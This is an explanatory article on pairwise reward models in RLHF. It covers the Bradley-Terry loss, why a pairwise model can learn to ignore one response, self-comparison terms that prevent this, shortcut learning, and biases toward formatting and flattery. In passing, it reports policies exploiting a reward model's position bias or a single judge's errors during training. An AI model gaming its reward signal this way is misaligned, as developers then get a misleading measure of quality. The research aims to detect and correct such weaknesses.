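# Pairwise reward models that ignore one of their inputs, and self-comparison terms that prevent it

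## Preference pairs and the models trained on them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which responses people prefer. Developers use its output to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, or to choose among their answers. They rely on a reward model because no formula measures how helpful an answer is and training produces too many answers for people to read. Most reward models are pointwise, meaning that they score one response at a time. A pairwise reward model takes two responses to the same prompt as input and estimates how much better the first is than the second.

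Both kinds learn from preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt, x, and a label for the better one. Suppose the prompt is "How long do I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" One response is "Six minutes, then put it in cold water." The other is "Boil it until it is done." An annotator picks the first, and the dataset stores the prompt, the better response w and the worse response l, but seldom anything more. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardAnything* that most preference datasets record which response was chosen but not why. A model has to learn from many pairs what the annotators cared about.

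Developers mainly use these pairs for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer first fine-tunes a language model on good example answers. Annotators then compare responses, and the developer trains a reward model on the resulting pairs. The language model, now called the "policy", then writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to its starting point. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, describes the reward model as a proxy for human judgment. Its mistakes therefore carry over to the policy, and Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) warn in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* that these can include bias.

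### The Bradley-Terry model

The label on a preference pair gives an order, and a model that returns scores needs a rule that links scores to orders. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write s(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, or s(y) when the prompt is fixed. The probability that people prefer w to l is then

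P(w preferred to l) = exp(s(w)) / (exp(s(w)) + exp(s(l))) = σ(s(w) − s(l)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training looks for scores that make the annotators' actual choices probable, so the loss for one pair is

−log σ(s(w) − s(l)).

This has become the default objective for reward models in RLHF, according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026).

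If the model gives the better egg answer a score of 1.5 and the worse one 0.5, the difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. With equal scores, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. With the scores reversed, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. The size of the loss's slope, which determines how strongly a pair pushes the scores apart, is one minus the predicted probability. It is 0.73 for the reversed pair, 0.27 for the correctly ordered one, and only 0.02 once the better answer leads by 4. Training therefore adjusts the scores mostly in response to pairs that the model still gets wrong or barely gets right.

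Adding 100 to both scores changes none of these numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. It warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value, because many different sets of scores give identical preference probabilities.

### Reading two responses at once

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard pointwise recipe. A language model takes the prompt and one response as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The developer uses the output at the last token as the score and discards the earlier outputs. To compare two responses, the developer runs the model once on each and subtracts one score from the other.

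A pairwise reward model, r(x, y1, y2), takes the prompt x and two responses in a single input and judges the first response, y1, against the second, y2. Its output is meant to estimate the reward gap, which is how much better y1 is than y2. The argument for this layout is that it lets the model compare the responses through attention, the mechanism by which the computation at each token draws on other tokens in the same input. A pointwise model scores the two egg answers in separate inputs, so they are compared only when one score is subtracted from the other. In a pairwise model, the computation at "until it is done" can draw on "six minutes" in the other answer, so the network can detect that only one answer gives a time. In many current language models, each token can attend only to earlier text, so the later response can draw on the earlier one but not the reverse, though the last token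 can still draw on both.

The loss needs little change for a pairwise model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of Meta's social chatbots, puts the better response first or second at random and trains the model as a classifier. The loss is −log σ(r(x, w, l)) when the better response comes first and −log(1 − σ(r(x, l, w))) when it comes second. Kumar and colleagues instead score each pair in both orders and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the difference between the two scores, which gives −log σ(r(x, w, l) − r(x, l, w)).

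Two-response models of this kind go back at least to late 2022, when *PairReranker* (2022) ranked machine-written text by putting a source text and two candidate outputs into one input. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) built its successor, PairRanker, into *LLM-Blender*, a system that collects answers from eleven open language models, ranks them and merges the best. They argued that answers from strong models may differ by only a few words but still differ a good deal in helpfulness, which a model that scores each answer alone can miss. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a ranking model at Google that reads a document and two summaries, labelled A and B, and outputs the letter of the better one.

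### Reasons to compare directly

Pointwise scores are hard to compare across prompts. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Bradley-Terry loss constrains only the differences between scores. Their general level can therefore drift from one prompt to the next. Nie and colleagues had this problem when they looked for difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average score. Longer conversations received systematically lower scores, and the method over-selected role-play and romance prompts by a factor of four. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) prefers pointwise models for judging generated images and credits them with absolute quality assessments that suit thresholds and filters. Nie and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that the loss alone produces an absolute scale.

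When two responses answer the same prompt, subtracting their pointwise scores cancels any offset they share, so drift between prompts is a weaker argument for pairwise models than it first appears. Subtraction cannot correct scores that rank the responses in the wrong order, though. *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2023) cites 2022 work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic for the finding that when two responses both score above some threshold, their pointwise scores no longer reliably show which is worse. It also cites SLiC-HF as evidence that estimating the gap between two responses directly is less noisy than subtracting two separate estimates.

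SLiC-HF provides suggestive evidence that ranking models judge summaries better than pointwise models. On held-out human comparisons, Zhao and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter ranking model chose the better summary 73.23% of the time, against 71.34% for a pointwise model of the same size. Human raters preferred summaries from a policy trained with the ranking model to those of an earlier RLHF system in 66% of comparisons, a statistically significant result. With the pointwise model, the figure was 56%, which was not significant. But the pointwise model had learned to label single summaries "Good" or "Bad" and never trained on score differences, so some of its deficit may come from that cruder target.

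Nie and colleagues made a fairer comparison, since their pointwise model used the Bradley-Terry loss and both models started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. On pairs where three annotators agreed, the pairwise model reached 72.87% and the pointwise model 70.86%. The advantage is again about two percentage points, which is useful but small, so accuracy on held-out pairs is weak evidence of whether a model compares two responses or scores each one separately and subtracts.

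Some preferences do not fit on a single scale. If three annotators rank three responses as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because s(A) would have to exceed s(B), s(B) exceed s(C), and s(C) exceed s(A). The Bradley-Terry model excludes such cycles by assuming, as *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* puts it, that preferences depend on "individual qualities" and not on interactions between the items. A pairwise model can represent the cycle by returning positive values for r(A, B), r(B, C) and r(C, A), and some researchers design models specifically to represent cycles. Cycles are still a problem when someone needs a ranking. Yu and colleagues note that they make Elo scores, the chess-style ratings often computed from pairwise results, unstable.

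Revision is the task that most directly requires a second response. Wang and colleagues trained a policy to improve an existing answer, so they wanted to reward the improvement itself. Suppose the draft is "Six minutes" and the revision is "Six minutes, then put it in cold water." The revision should get a positive reward. If the draft already contained the advice about cold water, the same revision would be a copy and should get no reward. A pointwise model gives the revision the same score in both cases. A pairwise model can distinguish them if it takes account of the draft. The draft is the reference response here, meaning the second response against which training scores the policy's output.

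### What comparison costs, and where developers pay for it

A pointwise model needs n calls to score n responses. A pairwise model that compares every response with every other needs n(n − 1)/2 calls, or twice as many if it reads each pair in both orders. Yu and colleagues count 45 comparisons for ten responses. These calls add up during training because some popular algorithms, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), sample a group of responses to each prompt and need a reward for every one. Generative reward models require still more computation because they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *IRPM* (2026) trains a pointwise generative model from preference pairs to avoid the overhead of pairwise models during reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues' own model scores all the candidates in a single call.

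Developers who can accept less information can make fewer model calls. Zhao and colleagues used a knockout tournament, which finds a winner among m candidates in m − 1 calls. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar shortcut, one pass of bubble sort, which picks the best of their eleven answers in ten comparisons instead of the 55 needed to compare every pair. They still compared every pair by default because it gave better selections. A developer can also compare every response with one fixed reference response. This takes one call per response, as pointwise scoring does, but each input is longer and the rewards depend on how well the model uses the reference.

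These drawbacks help explain why developers use pointwise and pairwise models for different tasks. Pointwise scoring is still the most widely used, according to Wu. Pairwise models are common for choosing or ranking responses. Liu and colleagues list PairJudge RM (2025), which compares solutions to mathematics problems, and RationaleRM (2026), which covers general tasks, code and writing. At Meta, Nie and colleagues used pointwise scores for reinforcement learning, then used both pointwise and pairwise models to measure how often a new chatbot beat its predecessor. Adding a second judge makes it harder for a policy to pass by exploiting the first judge's errors. Kumar and colleagues mention another compromise, in which a model trained on pairs of responses scores the policy's outputs during training with the second slot left empty, so each response gets an independent score but is not compared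 with another.

A pairwise reward model can reach a low loss on preference pairs even when its score depends only on the first response. Wang and colleagues observed this in an early version of their model, which in effect became a pointwise reward model.

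## How a model that reads two responses can ignore one of them

Wang and colleagues describe the failure in an appendix on how they chose their training objective. Their first objective only raised r(x, w, l), the score of the better response w judged against the worse response l, and lowered the reverse, r(x, l, w). The model learned to ignore its third argument, y2, which is the response that the scored one is judged against. This is a shortcut, meaning a rule that fits the training data without using the information the task is about.

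The model had access to y2 because the input gave the prompt, then y2, then y1, with a marker before each response. The tokens of y1 could therefore attend to y2, even in a network where tokens attend only to earlier text. Wang and colleagues mention the shortcut in one sentence and give no measurements, so their report shows that it occurred in one project, but not how completely the model ignored y2 or how common the shortcut is. Algebra shows that the loss allows the shortcut in any network.

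### Why the loss allows it

With the prompt fixed, the loss for one preference pair is

−log σ(r(w, l) − r(l, w)).

Kumar and colleagues train on the same expression, which can be called the difference loss. Now suppose that r(y1, y2) = f(y1), where f scores a single response. Then r(w, l) is f(w), r(l, w) is f(l), and the loss becomes

−log σ(f(w) − f(l)).

This is the pointwise Bradley-Terry loss. If f scores the better response above the worse one in every training pair, multiplying f by a large enough constant widens every difference and brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Such an f exists whenever the labels contain no contradictions or cycles, and large networks easily fit their training pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that a pointwise reward model overfitted after a single pass through shuffled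 comparisons.

For the two answers about boiling an egg, let f be 1.5 for "Six minutes, then put it in cold water" and 0.5 for "Boil it until it is done." The model returns 1.5 when the better answer comes first and 0.5 when the worse one does. The difference is 1 and the loss is 0.31, the same as for a pointwise model with those scores. But as an estimate of the reward gap, 0.5 is wrong even in sign, because a positive gap would mean that "Boil it until it is done" is better than the answer that gives a time.

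The loss misses this error because it depends on only part of r. Any pairwise score is the sum of two parts:

A(y1, y2) = ½[r(y1, y2) − r(y2, y1)], which changes sign when the responses swap places, and

S(y1, y2) = ½[r(y1, y2) + r(y2, y1)], which stays the same.

The difference loss equals −log σ(2A(w, l)), so it does not constrain S. The shortcut is the sum of a sound comparison of the two responses, A = ½[f(y1) − f(y2)], and an unwanted term, S = ½[f(y1) + f(y2)], which is their average score.

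The same algebra yields a whole family of models with identical losses. For any number α, let

r(y1, y2) = αf(y1) − (1 − α)f(y2).

Then r(w, l) − r(l, w) is f(w) − f(l) whatever α is. With α = 1 the model uses only the first response, with α = 0 only the second, and with α = ½ both equally. The difference loss is the same for all these models on every preference pair. Comparing a response with itself can tell them apart, because r(y, y) = (2α − 1)f(y), which is zero for every response only if α = ½ or f is zero everywhere. Wang and colleagues eventually fixed the problem by adding such comparisons to the loss. *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (2024), which also trains a model on two responses at once, likewise warns that the model may give two identical responses a nonzero score.

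### What a pairwise model can learn

The possible solutions differ in what they take from the input:

| What the score depends on | r(y1, y2) | Lowest difference loss on ranked data | Fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response only | f(y1) | 0 | Yes |
| Second response only | −f(y2) | 0 | Yes |
| Position only | c, a constant | 0.69 | Yes |
| Both responses, separately | g(y1) − g(y2) | 0 | Not if Bradley-Terry holds |
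| Both responses and their interaction | g(y1) − g(y2) + k(y1, y2) | 0 | No, if the interaction is real |

A model that uses only y1 can still rank responses correctly. Wang and colleagues counted y1 as the winner when r(y1, y2) exceeded r(y2, y1). If r(y1, y2) is just f(y1), this test checks whether f(y1) exceeds f(y2). A model that uses only y2 would score just as well on the test, but it would be useless for training a policy whose output goes in the first slot, because the reward would not depend on that output.

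A model that gives every pair the same score c gets a difference of c − c = 0, which leaves the difference loss at ln 2, or about 0.69, the same as guessing. A classification loss trains σ(r(y1, y2)) directly as the probability that y1 is better, so the model can learn to rely on position. If the better response always comes first, the loss is −log σ(r(w, l)), and a large constant score brings it close to zero without any use of the text. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, warns of this bias and averages the loss over both orders. Some bias remained, and policies easily exploited it during training, so the researchers chose the winner by the sign of r(y1, y2) − r(y2, y1), which cancels any constant.

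Real models can come close to the position-only solution on some tasks. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several pairwise reward models with the responses in different orders. RRM-7B scored 75.8% on an instruction-following benchmark in one order and 29.6% in another, an average of 52.7%, which is barely better than guessing. RM-R1-7B's accuracy varied by 11.9 points on a different benchmark but stayed near 70% or above, which suggests that it used both position and the content of the responses.

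#### When separate scores are enough

An additive model computes a function of y1 plus a function of y2. A model that uses only one response is a special case in which the other response's function is constant. The useful case is r(y1, y2) = g(y1) − g(y2), which gives a correct reward gap if the Bradley-Terry model holds. The difference loss counts this gap once in each order, so the fitted gap is half the Bradley-Terry gap, but this does not affect any ranking.

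Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley-Terry model from assumptions about annotators. Each response has a fixed utility. An annotator adds a personal bias to each utility and picks the response with the larger total. Across annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. If that difference is Gaussian instead, the curve relating utilities to preference probability changes slightly, but the probability still depends only on the difference in utilities, so an additive score is still adequate.

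In that setting, an additive pairwise model is correct even though it never compares the responses in detail. Scoring each response with a pointwise model and subtracting one score from the other would give the same result with less computation. Ignoring the interaction between two responses is an error only when people's preferences depend on it.

#### When the interaction matters

A relational model includes an interaction between the two responses that no pair of separate scores can reproduce. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, use a theorem from game theory to isolate it. If swapping y1 and y2 reverses the sign of the log-odds that people prefer y1 to y2, those log-odds split uniquely into f(y1) − f(y2) and a remainder that averages to zero over all opponents of any given response. The difference gives an overall ranking, and the remainder contains whatever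 depends on the particular pair.

Suppose three responses have log-odds of 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and 5 for a over c. Each response's f is its average result, counting 0 for a match against itself, so f(a) = (0 + 1 + 5)/3 = 2, f(b) = 0 and f(c) = −2. These scores predict gaps of 2, 2 and 4, leaving remainders of −1, −1 and 1. The majority preferences follow the order a, b, c with no cycle, but an additive model still cannot reproduce all three strengths. In a pure cycle, where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a by equal margins, all three averages are zero, so the remainders equal the full log-odds.

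A network trained with the difference loss can still learn this remainder. *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* (2023) shows this with artificial preferences built from a score difference and an interaction. A model of the form f(y1, y2) − f(y2, y1), the quantity inside the difference loss, stayed accurate when the interaction was strong. RankNet, which subtracts two single-item scores, failed in those cases but caught up as the interaction weakened. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses another relational form, which assigns each response a vector and combines the two vectors so that swapping them reverses the sign. With long enough vectors, it can represent any preferences with this sign reversal among a finite number of responses, including cycles.

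How much human preferences depend on interactions between the two responses is an empirical question. Huang and colleagues add an explicit cyclic component to a Bradley-Terry model and report consistent but modest gains on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, such as 1.23% with the small language model Gemma-2B-it. This suggests that scoring each response separately already captures most of what the benchmark measures. A pairwise model that shows no interaction is therefore not necessarily faulty. However, a model whose output stays the same when y2 changes from a poor answer to an excellent one is not estimating the gap in quality between the responses.

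### One pair per prompt

To reduce position bias, developers often use swap augmentation, training on each pair in both orders and reversing the label when the order is swapped. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) uses a lighter version that randomises the order. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) puts both orders in the same batch and argues that the model must then attend to "semantic content" instead of position. However, a model can still learn to predict the label from the content of only one response.

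With both orders, the classification loss for a pair is

−log σ(r(w, l)) − log σ(−r(l, w)).

A constant score can no longer fit the data. If it is large and positive, the first term is small and the second is large, and the best constant is zero, which gives 0.69 for each order. Now put r(y1, y2) = f(y1). The loss becomes

−log σ(f(w)) − log σ(−f(l)).

Setting f(w) to 4 and f(l) to −4 reduces each term to about 0.02, and larger magnitudes bring the total arbitrarily close to zero. The score must be positive in the original order, where w is in the first slot, and negative in the swapped order, where l is. These requirements do not conflict, because w never loses in the training data and l never wins. The model can therefore fit both orders by classifying single responses as good or bad.

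This situation is typical of preference data. Sun and colleagues note that N responses usually come with only N/2 comparisons, so each response appears in exactly one. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. A response that appears once either wins or loses, so it can be treated as simply good or bad, unlike a chatbot that wins some matches and loses others.

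Sun and colleagues recommend training such a classifier deliberately. They discard the pairing, label each response as a winner or a loser, and use the classifier's output before the logistic function as the reward. In their terms, the classifier estimates the marginal probability that a response wins, rather than the probability that it beats a particular rival. A pairwise model that ignores y2 learns the same quantity under the classification loss.

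They compared the classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, using existing reward models as simulated annotators. When picking the best of 500 responses to a prompt, the classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less when labels were noisy. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. In Zhao and colleagues' study, by contrast, a classifier of single summaries did worse than a model that read two. Together, the studies show that a model can select responses well without any information about the rival, so good selection is poor evidence that a pairwise model uses y2.

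### Three ranked responses

A third response creates a conflict under the classification loss. Suppose annotators rank a above b and b above c, and the developer trains on all six ordered pairs. Give the shortcut the scores f(a) = 4, f(b) = 0 and f(c) = −4:

| Input (y1, y2) | Is y1 better? | f(y1) | Classification loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | Yes | 4 | 0.02 |
| a, c | Yes | 4 | 0.02 |
| b, a | No | 0 | 0.69 |
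| b, c | Yes | 0 | 0.69 |
| c, a | No | −4 | 0.02 |
| c, b | No | −4 | 0.02 |

The model gives b the same score when b is compared with a, which is better, and with c, which is worse. Raising f(b) from 0 to 1 cuts the loss on (b, c) to 0.31 but increases the loss on (b, a) to 1.31, so their total rises from 1.39 to 1.63. Lowering f(b) to −1 swaps the two losses and gives the same total. The total is lowest at f(b) = 0, where each pair has a loss of ln 2. The average loss over the six ordered pairs therefore cannot fall below 0.23, however extreme the scores for a and c become.

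An additive model can get both signs right. If g is 4, 0 and −4 for a, b and c, then r(b, a) is −4 and r(b, c) is 4. Widening the gaps between these values brings the loss on all six pairs towards zero. Under the classification loss, training on every ordered pair of three ranked responses is therefore enough to give a model that uses y2 an advantage over one that ignores it.

The advantage grows with the number of responses, because more of them have mixed records. With four ranked responses, the shortcut's average loss cannot fall below 0.32, and with very many the limit approaches 0.5, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The 0.5 limit also applies to new prompts with one pair each, if the two responses are drawn at random from a wide range of quality and annotators never make mistakes. Even if the shortcut were given the exact rank of the response it reads, it would pick the winner only 75%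 of the time when it sees the pair in a single order. A model that learns general patterns can therefore gain from using y2 even when each training prompt has one pair, but a model that memorises which training responses won gains nothing more from it.

The difference loss removes even this advantage. With the same scores for a, b and c, the shortcut gives differences of 4 for a over b, 4 for b over c, and 8 for a over c. The losses are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.0003, and all three shrink further if the scores move further apart. The score for b now only has to lie between those of a and c, and no longer has to be positive in one comparison and negative in another.

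Ranking more responses per prompt would not rule out the shortcut, because any ranking without cycles can be written as a list of scores. If Wang and colleagues had collected ten ranked responses to every prompt, the shortcut would still have fitted them all. Cycles would raise its loss, but they would raise an additive model's loss by the same amount. Under the difference loss, whether a model learns the shortcut or an additive solution therefore depends on how training proceeds, not on the labels.

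## Why preference training favours shortcuts

Whether a network learns the shortcut depends on the gradient of the loss, which sets the direction and size of each training step. Write m for the margin, the amount by which the model puts the better response ahead. It is s(w) − s(l) for a pointwise model and r(w, l) − r(l, w) for a pairwise model with the difference loss. Differentiating −log σ(m) shows that a step on one pair changes the network's parameters in proportion to

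σ(−m) × ∇m,

where ∇m is the gradient of the margin, the direction of change that raises m fastest. The weight σ(−m) is one minus the predicted probability, so it shrinks as the margin grows, however the model arrived at that margin. A pair that the model ranks correctly because the better answer is longer gets the same small weight as one that it ranks correctly because the better answer is true.

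Suppose the better answer in every pair is both longer and more accurate, and the model's margin is m = 3a + b, where a is the coefficient for length and b is the coefficient for accuracy. Length has the factor of 3 because it is easy to detect. Each training step raises a three times as much as b, so if both start at zero, length always supplies nine-tenths of the margin. When the margin reaches 4, length contributes 3.6 and accuracy 0.4, and the weight on every pair has fallen to 0.02. The same amount of training without the length cue would have raised accuracy's contribution to 1.6. After ten times as much training, accuracy would contribute about 0.6 with the length cue and 4 without it.

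The model wrongly ranks pairs in which the better answer is shorter, so these pairs keep a large weight. They can still push the model towards accuracy, but a large network can also fit them by memorising each one.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Much of the research on why networks use only part of the available information has involved images. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on held-out data of the same kind, but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. The network classified similar new images well but did no better than guessing when the shapes swapped positions. Shape, position and the number of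 white pixels could each separate the stars from the moons in the training images, so no test on similar images could show which of them the network used. Testing a reward model on held-out preference pairs from the same dataset has the same limitation.

This account explains why shortcuts go unnoticed, but it does not predict which rule a network will learn. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, proposed that it learns the simplest one. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate two classes. In one of their datasets, each image placed a handwritten digit above a photograph. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to identify the class. Randomising the digits reduced the network's ability to separate the classes to chance, while randomising the photographs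 left it perfect.

Networks in the same study relied on the simplest feature even when it was less predictive than the others. In one synthetic dataset, the simplest feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the more complex features allowed 100%. Neither combining several networks nor adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered inputs, reliably fixed the problem.

Gradient starvation is one possible explanation for shortcuts, based on the shrinking weight σ(−m). The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Under the formal definition in *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020), one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens with two linked features of unequal strength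 in a simplified network. The proof assumes cross-entropy loss, which for two classes has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss.

In their simplest experiment, a network separated two groups of points with a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could narrowly separate the groups. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor common forms of regularisation (constraints that discourage overfitting) changed this.

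Their remedy is to penalise large outputs, which limits the network's use of the strong feature and leaves some error that it can reduce by learning the weaker one. They tested this on images of digits whose colour usually matched the label in training but usually contradicted it in the test. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with the penalty, and 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. The researchers used test data to tune the penalty, so a developer without such data should expect lower accuracy. The penalised network still learned colour, but it also learned shape. Pezeshki and colleagues compare the problem to a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows, where a reader who learns to notice only the arrows doesn't learn chess.

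Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, studied networks with two inputs, which makes their case the closest to a pairwise reward model. Each input had its own branch, and the branches exchanged information. The researchers measured how much the network used an input by withholding that input's information from the other branch and recording how much accuracy the other branch lost. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth video, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth information, while the depth branch lost 1% without colour information.

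They argue that a network comes to rely on the input it learns from fastest and then largely stops learning from the other. When they trained networks on two copies of the same input, individual networks could still rely mostly on one copy, although neither copy had an advantage on average. Strengthening L1 regularisation, which pushes parameters towards zero, made the imbalance worse.

Extra training steps for the neglected branch helped most where one input was misleading. They raised accuracy on a version of the coloured digits from 45.3% to 91.0%. On three-dimensional objects seen from the front and back, where either view alone gives almost 90%, accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 91.4%. Neglecting an input can therefore reduce accuracy very little when the inputs carry overlapping information.

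Many of these demonstrations used data built to contain a shortcut. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this to the lack of a general definition of a feature. They supply one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that the bias can do harm even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, if some groups are more complex for the model than others. Neither result establishes what happens in a reward model, which starts from a pretrained language model that may already represent accuracy well enough to make it an easy cue.

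### Larger updates for dissimilar responses

In reward models, the size of an update also depends on how different the two responses look to the network. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, derive this for pointwise models. The last layer computes the score as v·h + c, where h is the network's internal representation of the prompt and response (a long list of numbers), v is a list of learned coefficients and c is a constant. The margin is therefore v·(h_w − h_l), and its gradient with respect to v is h_w − h_l. An update to v has size

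σ(−m) × ‖h_w − h_l‖,

where the second factor is the distance between the two representations. For the rest of the network, a constant times the same product is an upper limit, provided that the network is sufficiently smooth.

If the model is equally wrong on two pairs, the pair whose representations are further apart changes the last layer more. For example, the representations of a careful answer and an irrelevant one might be 10 units apart, while those of "Boil the egg for six minutes" and "Boil the egg for sixty minutes" are 1 unit apart. The first pair then changes the last layer ten times as much, although the error in the second would ruin the egg.

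Xie and colleagues checked the effect by grouping pairs with nearly equal prediction errors. Within each group, the gradient grew with the distance between the two responses' representations. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, reasoning pairs had the closest representations and the smallest gradients. A correct solution and one with a single fatal mistake can share most of their text, so training is weakest on some of the pairs that most need close comparison.

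The proposed correction, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its representations and multiplies the result by a running average of that distance. In tests with two language models and two datasets, average accuracy on RewardBench rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points, and accuracy on reasoning rose by 3.3 to 7.6. Accuracy fell in some other categories, including a drop of 2.2 points on chat with Llama-3.2-3B and one of the datasets. The gains support the diagnosis but suggest that distance accounts for only a modest share of the models' errors.

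The same algebra applies to a pairwise model with the difference loss, except that the two representations come from the two orders of the same pair, (w, l) and (l, w). Xie and colleagues did not test this case.

### Surface cues that reward models learn

Showing that a reward model prefers long or heavily formatted answers does not prove a fault, because such answers may also contain more. To separate the two explanations, researchers edit a response so that only the cue changes. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took responses with a given formatting pattern, removed the pattern and asked preference models to choose between the versions. They made 200 such pairs for each pattern. A model without a format bias should pick the formatted version about half the time. The table gives the rates, in per cent, for a pairwise model, a pointwise Bradley-Terry model and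 GPT-4 Turbo, a general language model that the researchers used as a judge:

| Pattern | Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | FsfairX-Llama-3-8B (pointwise) | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 97.0 | 95.5 | 89.5 |
| List | 93.5 | 68.5 | 75.8 |
| Link | 84.8 | 64.5 | 87.3 |
| Emoji | 70.5 | 15.0 | 86.8 |
| Exclamation mark | 64.3 | 28.5 | 80.5 |
| Affirmative tone | 47.8 | 59.5 | 88.8 |

The pairwise model chose the bold version 97% of the time, even though it had both versions in its input and could have detected that their content was the same. Access to both responses therefore does not prevent a model from relying on a surface cue. We cannot tell from these figures whether the model compared the versions, because a model that only looked for bold text in the first response would produce the same result.

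A reward model can learn to prefer lists from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with lists from a dataset of about 70,000 pairs, and the resulting reward model chose lists 51% of the time. Adding roughly 500 pairs (0.7%) in which only the preferred response had a list raised the rate to 77.5%. This is plausibly because of how the gradient weights pairs. If two responses differ only in format, the model can rank them correctly only by format, so the pair's gradient weight stays near 0.5 until the model learns the cue.

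Editing the wording of answers reveals other biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make answers longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. They then had the model rewrite each edited answer to remove the cue, so both versions in a pair had passed through the model. For each cue, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgments per pair. The researchers compared the majority view with the choices of four reward models and three general language models acting as judges.

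The models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs overall, and the four reward models disagreed on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or technical jargon. The models' strong preferences sometimes matched people's. Models chose the list-like version in 89.5% of cases, but people liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them least on this cue, about 15% of the time. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did (about 50% of the time), while the general language models chose them roughly 75 to 85% of the time.

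The four reward models had been trained on the same preference pairs, so Bharadwaj and colleagues could check whether the labels favoured the cues. When only one of two responses contained a list, annotators had preferred it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. On the edited pairs, the presence of a cue had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Training had strengthened mild regularities in the data into much stronger preferences, as one would expect if easy cues account for most of the margin.

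#### Memorised sources and exceptions

Some cues are unrelated to what a response says. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained pointwise reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of the same data, with each preference pair in 20 of them. They measured memorisation of a pair as the difference in average success on it between models trained with the pair and models trained without it. They then looked for features that predicted this difference.

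In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 language models, the strongest predictor was which model had written each answer. The reward models were not given the models' names, so they must have picked up differences in style. They did especially badly on unseen pairs in which the user had preferred an answer from a generally unpopular model, but this deficit was much smaller on pairs they had been trained on. Similarly, they tended to rank a pair wrongly when the better answer was short, unless the pair had been in their training data. This suggests that they had memorised exceptions to a shortcut, which raises accuracy on the training set without improving the rule.

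Another of their findings seems to contradict the gradient argument. Pairs in which users strongly preferred one answer benefited most from training, although the model should rank such pairs correctly early and then give them little weight. But success on unseen pairs hardly rose with the strength of the user's preference, so pairs that were obvious to people were not much easier for the models. The researchers had also built the strength of preference into the loss for PRISM, but the relationship was similar in their second dataset, where the models received no such signal directly. Verhoeven and colleagues note that all these results are associations, and five runs without each pair leave considerable noise.

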